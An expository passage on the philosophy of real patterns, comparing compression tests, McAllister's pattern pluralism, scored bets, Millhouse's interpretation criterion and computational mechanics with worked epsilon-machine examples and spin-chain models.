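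Suñé and Martínez then build a string Q by adding 200 MB of fresh random digits, unrelated to D, to the end of A1. A program can discard the second half of Q and use only A1, so Q carries as much information about D as A1 does. Nothing shorter than about 600 MB can reproduce all of D, so nothing simpler than Q makes Q redundant. Q therefore counts as real, although half of it is noise. The same is true for any amount of padding that keeps the total below 600 MB.

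The short version of the definition leaves out projectibility, but adding that requirement probably wouldn't exclude Q. Anyone who can use A1 to predict part of the second copy of A can make the same prediction from Q by ignoring the noise.

Always preferring the shorter of two informative strings would not repair the definition, because half of A2 would then displace A1, even though the two contain different parts of D. Suñé and Martínez instead ask whether Q adds anything once P is known. Q is dispensable if there is a P for which K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q). A pattern is real if, for at least one dataset, it carries information and is not dispensable. Q fails this test because it adds nothing to A1, which is half as long.

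| String | Contents | Size | Still needed to rebuild D | Ladyman and Ross | Repaired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1, A2 and A3 | 600 MB | about 54 bytes | real | real |
| A1 | first third of A | 200 MB | about 400 MB | real | real |
| Q | A1 and noise | 400 MB | about 400 MB | real | not real |

The repair removes padding but leaves some other redundancy. Someone who has A doesn't need A1, but A1 stays real because only a simpler pattern can displace it, and A is longer. The same is true of every long stretch of A. This suits a science that finds its patterns piece by piece, but it admits more patterns than the principle of keeping only what a complete reconstruction requires.

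Suñé and Martínez also admit that, under their own definition, invented data can make any string real, and they think every definition derived from Dennett's has the same weakness. In their example, they write an arbitrary random string P twice and call the result a dataset. P then carries information about the dataset, and nothing simpler can replace it. They conclude that the data must come from actual empirical research, but they leave open what should count as such data.

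### Evidence from several kinds of measurement

Ladyman's 2026 chapter gives a partial answer, which he calls *triangulation*. Scientists accept that something exists when it shows up in independent kinds of measurement, at different scales and in different fields. Henri Poincaré did not accept that atoms exist until Jean Perrin determined their number, and he was most impressed that completely different processes gave matching results. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain large-scale data about rocks and fossils, but accepted them only after studying magnetism on the ocean floor. A random string that somebody has copied out twice fails this test because it turns up nowhere else.

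Someone could deliberately put the same string into several datasets, so a match between them counts only if the measurements are independent. We cannot tell this from the strings alone, without knowing how the instruments work and where the data came from. Triangulation is therefore evidence that a pattern is real, and it cannot be reduced to another condition about compression.

It also explains why Ladyman thinks the Game of Life can mislead people about science. Gliders appear in only one kind of data, the states of the cells, so they can't be checked with a second instrument. Temperature, by contrast, turns up in many contexts. The game also has an unquestioned bottom level, a finite grid whose cells fix everything else. In science, nobody knows whether there is a bottom level. Nor do the levels form a single series, since higher energy goes with smaller distances in particle physics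 but not in the physics of gravity.

This departs from Dennett, whose patterns are always patterns in some more basic record. As Wallace points out, Ladyman and Ross use the idea of a real pattern to relate the objects of a science to the phenomena it studies, rather than one level to the level below. They can therefore treat electrons as real patterns too, without having to say what those patterns are ultimately made of.

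### What is the structure?

Ladyman and Ross say that science describes the world's *modal structure*, meaning relations among phenomena that concern what is possible, necessary or probable. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, covers observed orbits but also implies that the Earth's orbit would be less stable without the Moon. A projectible pattern has to extend to such unobserved cases, so on this view every real pattern is part of the modal structure.

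In the symposium, Kyle Stanford doubted that any one thing could do all that Ladyman and Ross wanted structure to do. They wanted it to replace individual objects in fundamental physics, to survive when scientists abandon a theory, and to explain how theories predict surprising new phenomena. Stanford's counterexample was J. F. Meckel's prediction that human embryos must have gill slits at some stage. Meckel based it on his belief that embryos pass through the adult forms of their ancestors. Observation later confirmed the prediction, but biologists came to reject this supposed relation between development and evolution. They now think that embryos retain features of their ancestors' *embryos*.

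Ladyman and Ross answered that Meckel's idea was a hasty generalisation from selected observations and had never described a structure. In their view, the structures relevant to biology are mathematical generalisations about what information biological processes can transmit. This answer protects the claim that structure survives changes of theory, but Meckel's success then needs another explanation, and few of the patterns in the rainforest come with mathematics of that kind.

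Stanford also complained that modal structure explains nothing. He thought that saying a theory predicts new phenomena because it describes relations that hold in new cases only repeats that it predicts them. The reply was that believing an old theory captured real structure makes a practical difference, because it gives a scientist a reason to recover the theory's laws as a limit of the new theory, as Einstein did with the classical equation for gravity. That is a good reason for scientists to adopt the belief, but it doesn't quite explain why theories predict new phenomena, which is what Stanford had asked for.

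Humphreys asked whether the structure was physical or merely mathematical, and he called Ladyman and Ross's refusal to answer "an intellectual evasion". They replied that they would like to know, but saw no prospect of evidence that would distinguish the two.

### Fluids and atoms

Wallace gives a more definite account of structure, at least for physics. Years before his chapter, he proposed what he calls *Dennett's Criterion*, that a large-scale object is a pattern and is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. A fluid can then really be continuous even though it is made of separate atoms, because treating it as a continuum best describes the pattern in the atoms' behaviour. But he now thinks patterns are only part of the answer. A physicist who uses fluid dynamics and adds that fluids are real does nothing differently from one who just uses it, so it isn't clear what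 the word "real" contributes. Ladyman and Ross's definition relies on compression, which is more objective than usefulness, but Wallace asks what would settle the matter if somebody preferred a slightly different definition.

Wallace's solution is to start with the mathematics. Suppose one philosopher holds that density is a basic property of each point in a fluid and that mass comes from adding it up. Another holds that mass is basic and that density is mass divided by volume in ever smaller regions. The equations are the same in both cases, and physicists don't care which philosopher is right. He concludes that the equations represent the fluid directly, and that sentences about objects and properties are a useful but secondary translation.

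The relation between fluid and atoms is then a mathematical fact. With some assumptions about the starting conditions, physicists can show that a few of the quantities that describe the atoms approximately follow the Navier–Stokes equation, the basic equation of fluid dynamics, and that the rest need not be tracked. For dilute gases, they have also calculated properties such as viscosity from the atoms, and the results match measurements. None of this depends on anyone's purposes. Observers contribute afterwards, by choosing the most helpful words for what the mathematics describes.

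This gives Stanford a precise sense of "structure", but only where somebody has worked out how the theories are related. Wallace hesitates to go further, because he thinks that even a bacterium is far more complex than anything physicists study, and that most sciences rely too heavily on ordinary language for anyone to treat it as a mere translation of their equations. Nobody has derived the behaviour of a market from that of its traders the way physicists have derived fluids from atoms, so for now the case for calling a market a real pattern has to rest on how well descriptions of it predict.

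## Can any test separate real patterns from spurious ones?

In his chapter for the 2026 volume, McAllister argues that neither successful prediction nor a short description shows which patterns in data correspond to something in the world, and he concludes that all of them do. If he is right, a trader who imagines that prices rise in the seventh minute of every hour has found a pattern as real as any other.

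### Any pattern plus a remainder

McAllister defines a pattern as an additive part of a dataset. He writes E(x) = A(x) + R(x), where E is the data, A is the pattern, and R is the remainder. He calls R noise, whether or not it comes from measurement error. Since we can choose any A and subtract it from E to find R, every dataset contains every pattern of the same length, at some level of noise.

In binary data, the remainder is a list of symbols to flip. The record 01010001 is "01" four times with one symbol flipped. It is also "0011" twice with three symbols flipped, and eight 1s with five flipped.

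Scientists often find several patterns in the same data. Oceanographers measuring sea level around the world find that the surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. They also find that it is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because gravity is uneven, and about 20 centimetres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. Someone studying one of these patterns treats the others as noise.

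McAllister sets two conditions for any test for real patterns. It must not assume we already know what the world contains, and it must not depend on anyone's preferences. His example for the first condition is electromagnetic induction. Nineteenth-century physicists explained the current in a wire differently depending on whether the wire or the magnet was moving through the ether. The measurements were the same in both cases, so Einstein concluded that there was only one phenomenon. Nobody could have objected that the measurements had different causes, because that was the point in dispute.

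McAllister thinks Ladyman and Ross's definition violates both conditions. It refers to physically possible devices, so it relies on current physics. He also reads its rule against redundancy as allowing only one real pattern per dataset, purely for convenience. The second objection seems too strong, since the strings A and A1 in Suñé and Martínez's example both qualify as real patterns under the definition.

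### The case against prediction and compression

Suppose two patterns, P and Q, each fit a first dataset with 10% noise. In a second dataset, P again has 10% noise, but Q has 30%. Most people would say that P is projectible and Q is not. McAllister replies that Q is present in the second dataset too, so we have only learned that it is noisier than we thought. To call Q spurious, we would need a reason to think that patterns with 10% noise correspond to structures in the world and patterns with 30% do not. He also denies that the order in which scientists collect data could affect what exists. A final dataset of every observation ever made would still contain every pattern, and there would be no later data to test them on.

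His argument against economy of description is that the best compression of a dataset depends on all its causes, not just the one that interests us. Suppose a device prints "01" over and over, and random interference flips 10% of the symbols. The shortest description of the record uses the pattern 0101. An experimenter then adds a second device, which flips the second and third symbols in every group of four. The record now mostly follows 0011, and 0101 matches only half of it, although the first device works as before.

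So compression can miss a real cause. McAllister also wants to show that it can select a bogus pattern, one that nothing in the world causes, but the example doesn't support this. The two devices working together cause the pattern 0011 in the new record. Rearranging an experiment until a bogus pattern fits the results gives that pattern a cause.

### Is every pattern evidence of something?

McAllister changed his mind about whether all patterns are real. In *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* (1997), he held that investigators stipulate which patterns count as phenomena. He rejected the idea that all patterns do, because there would then be infinitely many phenomena. In *What do patterns in empirical data tell us about the structure of the world?* (2009), he accepted that consequence and called the world "radically polymorphous", meaning that it contains all possible structures. He denies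 that this is relativism. In his view, the structures exist for every observer, and observers choose only which ones to study.

His main argument is that the world causes the whole of a dataset, so it must also cause every additive part. He supports this with cases in which one scientist's noise became another's evidence. For example, astronomers studying starlight used to disregard the lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere left in their records. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to trace how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

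The argument fails for patterns that someone chooses without looking at the data. Suppose we toss a coin a million times this morning and record the results as a string of numbers, S. We can write a list of a million sea levels measured last year as S plus a remainder, so S is an additive part of that list. But the sea had no influence on S, so someone who has only S learns nothing about the sea. Griffin's ozone lines, by contrast, varied with the ozone. Her case shows that noise can contain evidence, but not that every possible component of a dataset is evidence.

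### A scored bet

We can bet on patterns to compare them without choosing a noise threshold. A bettor predicts a string of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time, giving a probability for each possible symbol. The score for each prediction is 1 + log₂ q, where q is the probability the bettor gave to the symbol that came up. A bettor who always gives 50% scores zero.

If a pattern has 10% noise, the bettor should assign 90% probability to whatever the pattern predicts. The bettor then gains about 0.85 bits with each success and loses about 2.32 with each failure, an average gain of about 0.53 bits per symbol. For a noise level p, the average gain is 1 − H(p) bits, the same as the saving per dot in Dennett's frames.

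A bettor earns nothing from a pattern with 50% noise, and loses about 0.74 bits per symbol by betting as if the noise were 10%. A pattern with 90% noise is as useful as one with 10%, because the bettor can bet on the opposite each time.

McAllister is therefore right that Q's extra noise is no reason to call it spurious, since even with 30% noise it still saves 0.12 bits per symbol. But the 50% level is where a pattern stops helping with prediction, so it is not a convention. Most patterns are close to this level. Of all the possible patterns for a record of 1,000 symbols, about 95% match between 469 and 531 of the symbols. Every pattern is present in McAllister's sense, but nearly all of them fit the record about as well as a string of coin tosses would.

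Some patterns fit much better simply because somebody copied them from the data. The bettor can't do this because he has to choose a pattern before seeing the symbols. When all the data are already in, we can prevent copying by counting the length of the pattern's description. The philosopher Steve Petersen makes this requirement explicit in *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations* (2023), in a reply to McAllister. He counts a program as a pattern in some data only if the program and its noise term are together shorter than the data.

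For example, a pattern that matches 90% of a random record of 1,000 symbols saves about 531 bits on the record. But describing the pattern takes at least about 531 bits, because a random record can't be compressed. This test also works for McAllister's final dataset, because it doesn't need later observations.

A compression test doesn't exclude faint patterns. McAllister points out that the twentieth-century warming trend is much noisier in temperature records than the daily cycle, yet scientists accept both. In binary data, a pattern with 45% noise saves only about 7 bits over 1,000 symbols, which is rarely enough to offset the bits needed to describe it, but over a million symbols it saves about 7,200 bits.

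### Several patterns in the same data

Petersen was answering McAllister's *Model Selection and the Multiplicity of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2007), in which McAllister objects that compression-based methods choose a single best model even when the data contain several patterns. Petersen agrees that there is an ideal explanation, the pattern part of the shortest possible description, but thinks scientists rarely have it. They usually have partial explanations, patterns that make the ideal explanation easier to describe. A programmer trying to compress a temperature record as far as possible would include both the daily and the yearly cycle, so both are part of the truth.

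He also measures how much two partial explanations overlap. Suppose one gives 100 bits of information about the ideal explanation, the other gives 60, and together they give 130. The overlap is 30 bits, half of what the weaker one gives, so the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the two don't overlap, and a score of 1 means one adds nothing to the other.

McAllister's own examples, the patterns in sea level and in temperature, all plausibly allow a shorter description of the record. They are therefore good evidence that a dataset can contain many real patterns, but not that an arbitrary string is a real pattern.

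### Is winning bets only a practical advantage?

McAllister would probably call the scored bet pragmatic, because a bettor wants to win. He allows scientists to choose patterns on any criteria they like, including a preferred noise level, but says these choices have no bearing on what exists. On his view, a pattern that doesn't help anyone win bets is still the effect of some cause.

But the bettor, like Dennett's gamblers, doesn't decide which patterns win, and scoring the bets requires no assumptions about the world's structures. The test therefore seems to meet both of McAllister's conditions, at least as a way of telling which patterns carry information about the data. He could still insist that "real" means something else, but his argument that every pattern has a cause doesn't supply another meaning that would make the coin tosses evidence about the sea.

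In *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism* (2010), Brading makes a similar reply with an analogy from Newton's mechanics. We can treat any body as moving freely and then invent forces to explain how everything else moves. Newton's first law still has content, because it is a substantial fact that some choice of body lets us explain all the motions with *simple* forces. Similarly, all patterns fit the data trivially, but only some are robust, meaning that scientists can reproduce them and detect them by different methods. She concedes that different patterns are robust in different contexts and for different interests, so robustness doesn't show that the world has one unique structure.

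Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, thinks critics ask too much of the bare definition of a pattern, because it was never meant to rule out every perverse example a philosopher might invent.

If a string has more 1s than 0s, anyone can profit by betting on 1, but Petersen notes that this doesn't explain why there are more 1s. A losing bet is also limited evidence, because it may only reflect what the bettor can measure. Suppose a machine prints "01" repeatedly, and someone tosses a coin to decide whether to flip each symbol. The resulting record is noise, and no bet on it can win on average. But an observer who also has the list of coin tosses can undo the flips and predict every symbol. Under the same scoring rule, an observer with better measurements may gain a full bit per symbol from a pattern that gains another observer nothing.

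### How much do we have to read in?

Tyler Millhouse published two papers in 2021 about a step that the bet takes for granted, getting from the system to the data. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, one of the two, objects to treating high-level models as compressed records of a system's details. For instance, an economist's model of inflation and interest rates may compress the monthly figures for both, but it doesn't compress the record of everything people bought. Somebody first has to calculate an inflation rate from those purchases, and a different method might produce a different pattern.

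In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse therefore judges a pattern by this step of interpretation. The step can be written as a program that takes the detailed state of a system as input and outputs the corresponding state of the high-level model. If a short program can do this faithfully, the system really has the pattern. The longer the program has to be, the less real the pattern is.

We could interpret the ticks of a clock as a game of chess by making a table that assigns a board position to each tick. But the table needs a new line for every move, so the program grows with the game, and the table supplies all the chess. To read the moves of the chess computer in the Game of Life, we need a program that recognises certain streams of gliders. That program may be long, but its length stays the same however many games the machine plays. McAllister's arbitrary patterns are like the chess game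 read into the clock. We can get any string from the sea levels, but only with a program that contains the remainder, which is usually about as long as the data.

The Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was working, illustrates the idea with a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. They designed the study to warn neuroscientists about reading too much into their data. Other scans, however, give compelling evidence that activity in certain parts of the brain corresponds to behaviour such as finding one's way through a landscape.

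Such a signal can arise by luck. Suppose a scan covers 10,000 points in the brain, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the task by luck. About ten will match, even in a dead fish. A match with a probability of 1 in 1,000 provides about 10 bits of evidence, but picking out one point among 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so one match isn't enough to justify singling out that point. If the same point matched again in a second scan, the evidence would total about 20 bits, while picking out the point would still take about 13.

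Millhouse's criterion is a matter of degree, so it doesn't divide patterns into real and spurious ones, as McAllister's opponents had hoped to do. It can rank the chess computer above the clock, but it sets no limit on how long an interpretation can get before a pattern stops being real.

### Choosing a programming language

Both compression and Millhouse's criterion depend on the length of programs, and a program's length depends on the language. Mathematicians usually answer that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. Suppose that the shortest Python program for a string is 5,000 bits long. A programmer can write a Python interpreter in C and put it in front of that program, so the shortest C program for the string is at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the interpreter. In general, K_C(x) ≤ K_Python(x) + c, where c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for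 every string x. The same argument works in the other direction, with a C interpreter written in Python.

The constant can be very large, however. *Composition as pattern* (Petersen 2018) describes how to compress any chosen string to a single bit. We change an ordinary language so that the program "1" prints the chosen string. Every other program now starts with a 0 and otherwise works as before, so it gets only one bit longer. In the new language, even a record of a million coin tosses has a one-bit description. The mathematicians' guarantee still holds, but an interpreter for this language has to contain the million tosses.

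Even with less artificial languages, whether a short record contains a real pattern can depend on the language used. Frame E, Dennett's picture with 33% noise, leaves only 77 bits for describing the bar code pattern. If one language can describe bar code in 50 bits and another needs 550, the frame has a real pattern in the first language but perhaps not in the second. With a million dots and the same noise, the pattern would save about 85,000 bits, and the difference of 500 would hardly matter. Millhouse's measure has the same weakness, since a change of language can reverse the ranking of short interpretations.

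Petersen suggests using a very small universal computer as the standard, since it has little room for built-in preferences. He compares this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of the words "green" and "grue". In one common version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone has examined it before a certain date, or if it is blue and no one has. Most people think "green" is the more natural word, and Petersen is tempted to say that the small computer is also the more natural choice. But small computers differ from one another too, so the choice of standard is still somewhat arbitrary, though less so.

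He adds that a pattern that depends on an observer's computing machinery still doesn't depend on what the observer thinks. People can be wrong about what their brains could compress, just as they can be wrong about what their eyes could see. He expects people to agree about most ordinary objects, whatever the exact standard, because humans have similar brains and those objects can be compressed enormously.

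Betting on new symbols avoids having to choose a language, because the score depends only on the probabilities the bettor gives. Someone who uses Petersen's altered language can print the old million coin tosses with one bit, but still has only a 50% chance of guessing the next toss.

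## How does computational mechanics build the smallest best predictor?

A bettor who predicts a record one symbol at a time has to decide how much of the past to remember. Remembering everything never makes the bets worse, but the memory required grows with every symbol. Computational mechanics is a method for finding the least a bettor can remember and still bet as well as one who remembers everything.

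Computational mechanics starts from a *process*, meaning all the sequences a source could produce together with their probabilities, whereas Dennett started from a single record. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved the main results in *Computational Mechanics*. They assumed that the process is stationary and produces one symbol from a fixed list at each step, and that the observer knows the probabilities exactly and predicts the process only from its past. Real observers have to estimate the probabilities from limited data, which is a separate problem.

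### Sorting the histories

Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, that is, if P(future | x) = P(future | x′) for futures of every length.

Suppose a program either places an order (1) or rests (0) every minute. It always places an order after resting, and flips a fair coin to decide what to do after placing an order. Its record, such as 1101011101, never contains two 0s in a row. Physicists call this the golden mean process. There are 2 possible records of one minute, 3 of two minutes, then 5, 8 and 13. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) explains that the ratio between successive counts approaches the golden ratio.

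To find the causal states, we can sort the histories by their forecasts for the next symbol, then for the next two symbols, and so on, splitting a group whenever its members' forecasts differ. The next symbol is certain to be 1 after any history that ends in 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 after any history that ends in 1, so these forecasts give two groups.

After a 1, the next two symbols are 01 half the time, and 10 or 11 a quarter of the time each. After a 0, they are 10 or 11 with equal probability. Earlier symbols don't change these probabilities, or those of longer futures, because the program's rule depends only on its last action. The process therefore has exactly two causal states. State A contains every history that ends in 1, and state B contains every history that ends in 0.

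The epsilon-machine consists of these states and the probabilities of moving between them:

| Current state | Next symbol | Probability | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | A |
| A | 0 | 1/2 | B |
| B | 1 | 1 | A |

We can also run this table forwards. *A Brief Introduction to Information Theory, Excess Entropy and Computational Mechanics* (Feldman, 1998) describes this as a random walk through the machine, which produces strings with the same statistics as the original. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) applies the same construction to agents and their surroundings.

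In every epsilon-machine, the current state and the next symbol together determine the new state, a property called *unifilarity*. If two histories in the same state led to different states after the same symbol, they would give different probabilities for some future beginning with that symbol, so they could not have been in the same state. An observer who knows the current state can therefore discard the old record and update the state from each new symbol.

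### Memory, randomness and predictive information

The program enters B only from A, and does so on half of its steps from A, so B is half as common as A. It is therefore in A two-thirds of the time and in B one-third.

The statistical complexity, C, is the entropy of the causal states:

C = (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits.

A single device would need a whole bit to store the state. Because A is more common than B, compressing the states of many such programs together could bring the average per program close to the lower figure.

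The entropy rate, h, is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who knows the current state. That uncertainty is 1 bit in A and 0 bits in B, so h = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 0.667 bits per step.

The predictive information, E, is the information that the future gives about the current state, because the past affects the future only through that state. If the next symbol is 0, the state must have been A, because a 0 never follows a 0. If the next symbol is 1, the state was equally likely to have been A or B. Later symbols give no further information about which it was, since the program is in A after a 1 either way. The next symbol is 1 two-thirds of the time, and 1 bit of uncertainty then remains, so E = 0.918 − 0.667 ≈ 0.252 bits. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives the same value.

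By the same reasoning, E can never be larger than C, because the future can't give more information about the state than there is uncertainty about it. Shalizi and Crutchfield therefore warn against treating E as the amount of information a process stores. A predictor has to store whether the program has just rested, but two-thirds of the time the next symbol is 1 and the future would have looked the same from either state. *Information erasure lurking behind measures of complexity* (2009) measures this waste with the ratio E/C, which is 0.27 here.

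In this example, C = E + h because each symbol leads to a different causal state. C is therefore the uncertainty about a single symbol, 0.918 bits. Knowing the past removes E = 0.252 bits and leaves h = 0.667 bits. The equation fails for a fair coin, where heads and tails lead to the same causal state, so C and E are zero but h is 1 bit. The general formula is C = E + Rh, which applies when the causal states correspond one-to-one to blocks of the last R symbols.

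Sometimes no fixed number of recent symbols is enough to identify the causal state. Another program might repeatedly flip a coin and then either rest for one minute (0) or place an order in each of two successive minutes (11). Its orders come in runs of even length, so physicists call this the Even Process. One causal state contains the histories after which the program is about to flip the coin, and the other contains those that stop halfway through a pair of orders. An observer who sees a long run of 1s has to count back to the last 0 to know which state applies. *Anatomy of a Bit* (2011) therefore describes the process as having infinite Markov order.

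Its causal states also have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so C and h are the same as before. But E is now 0.918 bits, the same as C. Someone who sees only the future can tell which state the program was in by counting the 1s before the first 0, because an odd number means it was halfway through a pair. So two processes can be equally random and require equal memory even though the past gives far more information about the future in one than in the other.

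### Why no equally good predictor is smaller

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare causal states with every other way of sorting histories into classes, such as by the last two symbols. They prove that causal states predict as well as the whole past, and that any other sorting that predicts equally well needs more memory.

Causal states predict as well as anything based on the past can. No way of sorting histories into classes can predict better than the full history, because the history determines its class and discarding information never reduces uncertainty on average. Replacing a history with its causal state leaves the forecast unchanged, because all the histories in that state give the same forecast.

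Causal states need the least memory of any sorting that predicts as well as they do. If a sorting puts histories from two causal states in the same class, its forecast for that class is a mixture of two different forecasts, and a mixture is more uncertain than its components are on average. If we merged A and B in the first program, for example, we would always predict a 1 with probability 2/3, and our uncertainty would rise from 0.667 to 0.918 bits per step. So each class in a sorting that predicts as well as the causal states must lie within a single causal state. The class therefore determines the causal state, so storing the class takes at least C bits.

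Sorting by the last two symbols gives three equally common classes, 01, 10 and 11, so storing the class takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. This is 0.667 bits more than C, but the extra memory doesn't improve prediction, because 01 and 11 give the same forecast.

The same argument shows that the sorting into causal states is unique. Suppose another sorting predicts equally well and also needs exactly C bits. Each of its classes lies within one causal state. Splitting a causal state into several classes would take more than C bits, so each causal state must be a single class. The two sortings are therefore the same apart from their labels, except possibly in how they treat histories with zero probability, which don't affect predictions.

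In computational mechanics, the observer doesn't have to guess a coarse-graining and then check whether it is enough for prediction, as the analyst did with the average in the market of ten trading programs. *What Is a Macrostate?* explains that causal states are the coarsest sorting of histories that keeps all the predictive information. In a strong sense, this makes them a discovery about the process, although the process itself still depends on what the observer measures.

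The result applies to observers who want to predict futures of every length. An observer who only wants to predict the next symbol may be able to store less. In the endlessly repeated cycle 001, the next symbol is 0 both after the 1 and after the first 0. An observer could merge those two states and store 0.918 bits instead of 1.585. But after seeing the next 0, this observer would have to look back at the record to know whether a 0 or a 1 came next.

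It also assumes that the observer can keep track of the state. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026), which builds machines from the waiting times between flashes of radio waves from space, reports that no other *unifilar* model has fewer states. A model without that restriction can sometimes produce strings with the right statistics using fewer states, but an observer can't always tell from the strings which state the model is in.

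C is the minimum for ordinary, classical memory. *Quantum-Enhanced Inference of Conditional Future Probabilities with Reduced Memory Cost* (2026) gives a separate measure for memory stored in quantum states. Two quantum states can partly overlap, so a quantum device doesn't have to fully separate A from B when their futures might turn out the same. In the standard construction, the first program needs about 0.55 bits of quantum memory. The classical theorem still holds, but the smallest best predictor depends on the kind of memory available.

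### What "causal" means here

Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use causation in an extremely weak sense, taken from David Hume. For Hume, one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first. Shalizi and Crutchfield replace "always follows" with "follows with fixed probabilities". An observer can check this from a record of the system, without interfering with it.

Under this definition, an epsilon-machine can correctly predict an undisturbed record and still be wrong about what happens when somebody interferes. Suppose the first program has no rule of its own and copies a hidden scheduler, which never issues two 0s in a row. The log would have the same statistics, so the epsilon-machine would be the same. Now suppose the program has just placed an order, and an operator cancels it and writes a 0 in the log instead. If the program consults the log, it is certain to place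 an order next. If it copies the scheduler, it will place one only half the time, because the scheduler last issued a 1. The epsilon-machine always predicts an order after a 0, so its prediction after the intervention is correct only if the program consults the log.

*Causal blankets* (2020) similarly argues that causal states are certain to support claims about what would have happened otherwise only if the observer has measured the whole system. When part of the system is hidden, as the scheduler is, the states are causal only in the economist Clive Granger's sense, which concerns how much one thing helps to predict another. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) builds on computational mechanics but learns its higher-level causes from experiments, so it can distinguish the effect of setting a variable from what an observer can infer by seeing it.

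An epsilon-machine can still help test a causal theory. According to the Bactra notebook entry *Computational Mechanics* (1999), observers may not be measuring the causally important variables, but any proposed mechanism has to reproduce the machine found in the data, or one of the two is wrong. The machine in the example would rule out a program that flips a fair coin every minute, but not the hidden scheduler.

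### What compression of a single record leaves out

Kolmogorov complexity, K, and statistical complexity, C, are both measured in bits, but K is the number of bits needed to reproduce one particular string exactly, while C is the number needed to predict a process.

Feldman explains that for a typical long string, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string, divided by the number of symbols equals the entropy rate h. The table compares the two measures for records of a million symbols. It leaves out the fixed part of K, which depends on the programming language.

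| Process | Approximate K, in bits | h | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin that lands heads 90% of the time | 469,000 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| No two 0s in a row | 667,000 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| Even runs of 1s | 667,000 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| 01 repeated | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 coin flips, repeated as a block | 1,000 | 0 | 9.97 | 9.97 |

A long record of fair coin flips has the largest K of any record of its length, but its C is zero because past flips don't help predict later ones. A cycle that repeats every p symbols has a C of log₂ p, because a predictor has to know which of p equally common positions the cycle has reached. Its h is zero because someone who knows the position can predict every later symbol.

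C measures the memory needed to keep track of a process's current state, and excludes the information needed to learn or store the epsilon-machine. The repeated block in the last row shows the difference. Its epsilon-machine has 1,000 states, and writing the machine down takes about 1,000 bits because the block came from coin flips. But someone who already has the machine needs only about 10 bits to keep track of the current position. All cycles of the same length have the same C, however simple or complicated their contents.

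Using a process instead of a single record corrects two features of Dennett's account. One is that lucky data, such as coin flips that happen to alternate perfectly, can pass his test. But the coin has only one causal state, however a particular run turns out, so its past flips don't help predict the next one.

The other correction is to measure a pattern separately from its exceptions. A full description of one of Dennett's frames uses bits on the dots that break the bar code pattern, although nobody would call those dots part of the pattern. Suppose that the bar code continued forever in a single row, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones and random errors throughout. The causal states would be the 20 positions in the cycle, so C would be log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits. Raising the noise from 1% to 25% would leave C unchanged but raise h from about 0.08 bits per dot to 0.81. C therefore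 measures the regularity and h measures the noise, whereas Dennett's total adds the two together.

Shalizi and Crutchfield credit Dennett as the first, as far as they know, to give error-tolerant predictors a central role in an account of what patterns are. They object that he applied these predictors to a single configuration and added noise afterwards. Noise involves probabilities, which belong naturally to a whole collection of possible configurations.

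However, C can stay high even when the pattern barely improves prediction. If the noise in the endless bar code rises to 49%, C is still 4.32 bits, because a long enough history reveals the position and the position still slightly changes the forecast. But the pattern now saves only about 0.0003 bits per dot. At exactly 50%, all positions give the same forecast and C drops to zero. A high C therefore shows only that perfect prediction takes a lot of memory, so an observer who wants to save memory has to weigh the memory needed against the improvement in prediction.

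The two approaches also give different answers for the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A record of its flips compresses to less than half its length, so it contains a real pattern by Dennett's test. Shalizi and Crutchfield count something as capturing a pattern only if it shows how different parts of the process depend on one another. The flips are independent, so by this definition there is no pattern. Yet a bettor who knows about the bias gains about 0.53 bits per flip. Shalizi and Crutchfield's definition seems right for measuring organisation, but too narrow for deciding whether the data contain anything to exploit.

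### A row of magnets

In *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?*, Aguilar (2026) applies these measures to simple models of magnets. Each model is an endless row of *spins*, tiny magnets that point up or down. The temperature and the forces between the spins determine how likely each arrangement is. Physicists commonly describe such a system by its magnetisation, which depends on how many more spins point one way than the other. But without an outside magnetic field, magnetisation is zero whether the spins point at random or alternate perfectly.

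Computational mechanics distinguishes the two cases without anyone having to guess in advance that alternation is the pattern to look for. In the random material, C and E are zero and h is 1 bit per spin, while in the alternating material, C and E are 1 bit and h is zero.

To apply the method, Aguilar treats the spins to the left of a point as the past and those to the right as the future. In the simplest model, where each spin interacts only with its immediate neighbours, the machine can be derived directly from the physics. To forecast the right half of a stretch of spins, Aguilar divides the probability of the whole stretch by the probability of its left half. Everything about the left half cancels out except its last spin, so there are at most two causal states, one for "last spin up" and one for "last spin down". "Causal" here clearly means only "predictive", because the row is not a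 sequence in time and the spins on the left don't produce those on the right.

In another model, each spin also interacts with the spins two places away and tends to point the opposite way from them. When this effect is strong and the force between immediate neighbours is weak, Aguilar finds that h is about 0.42, E about 1.17 and C about 2 bits. The causal states are now the four possible combinations of the last two spins, so C should equal E + 2h, and 1.17 + 0.84 is 2.01. The most likely arrangements repeat up, up, down, down. Aguilar checked these arrangements separately, using the probabilities that follow from the physics for short stretches of spins.

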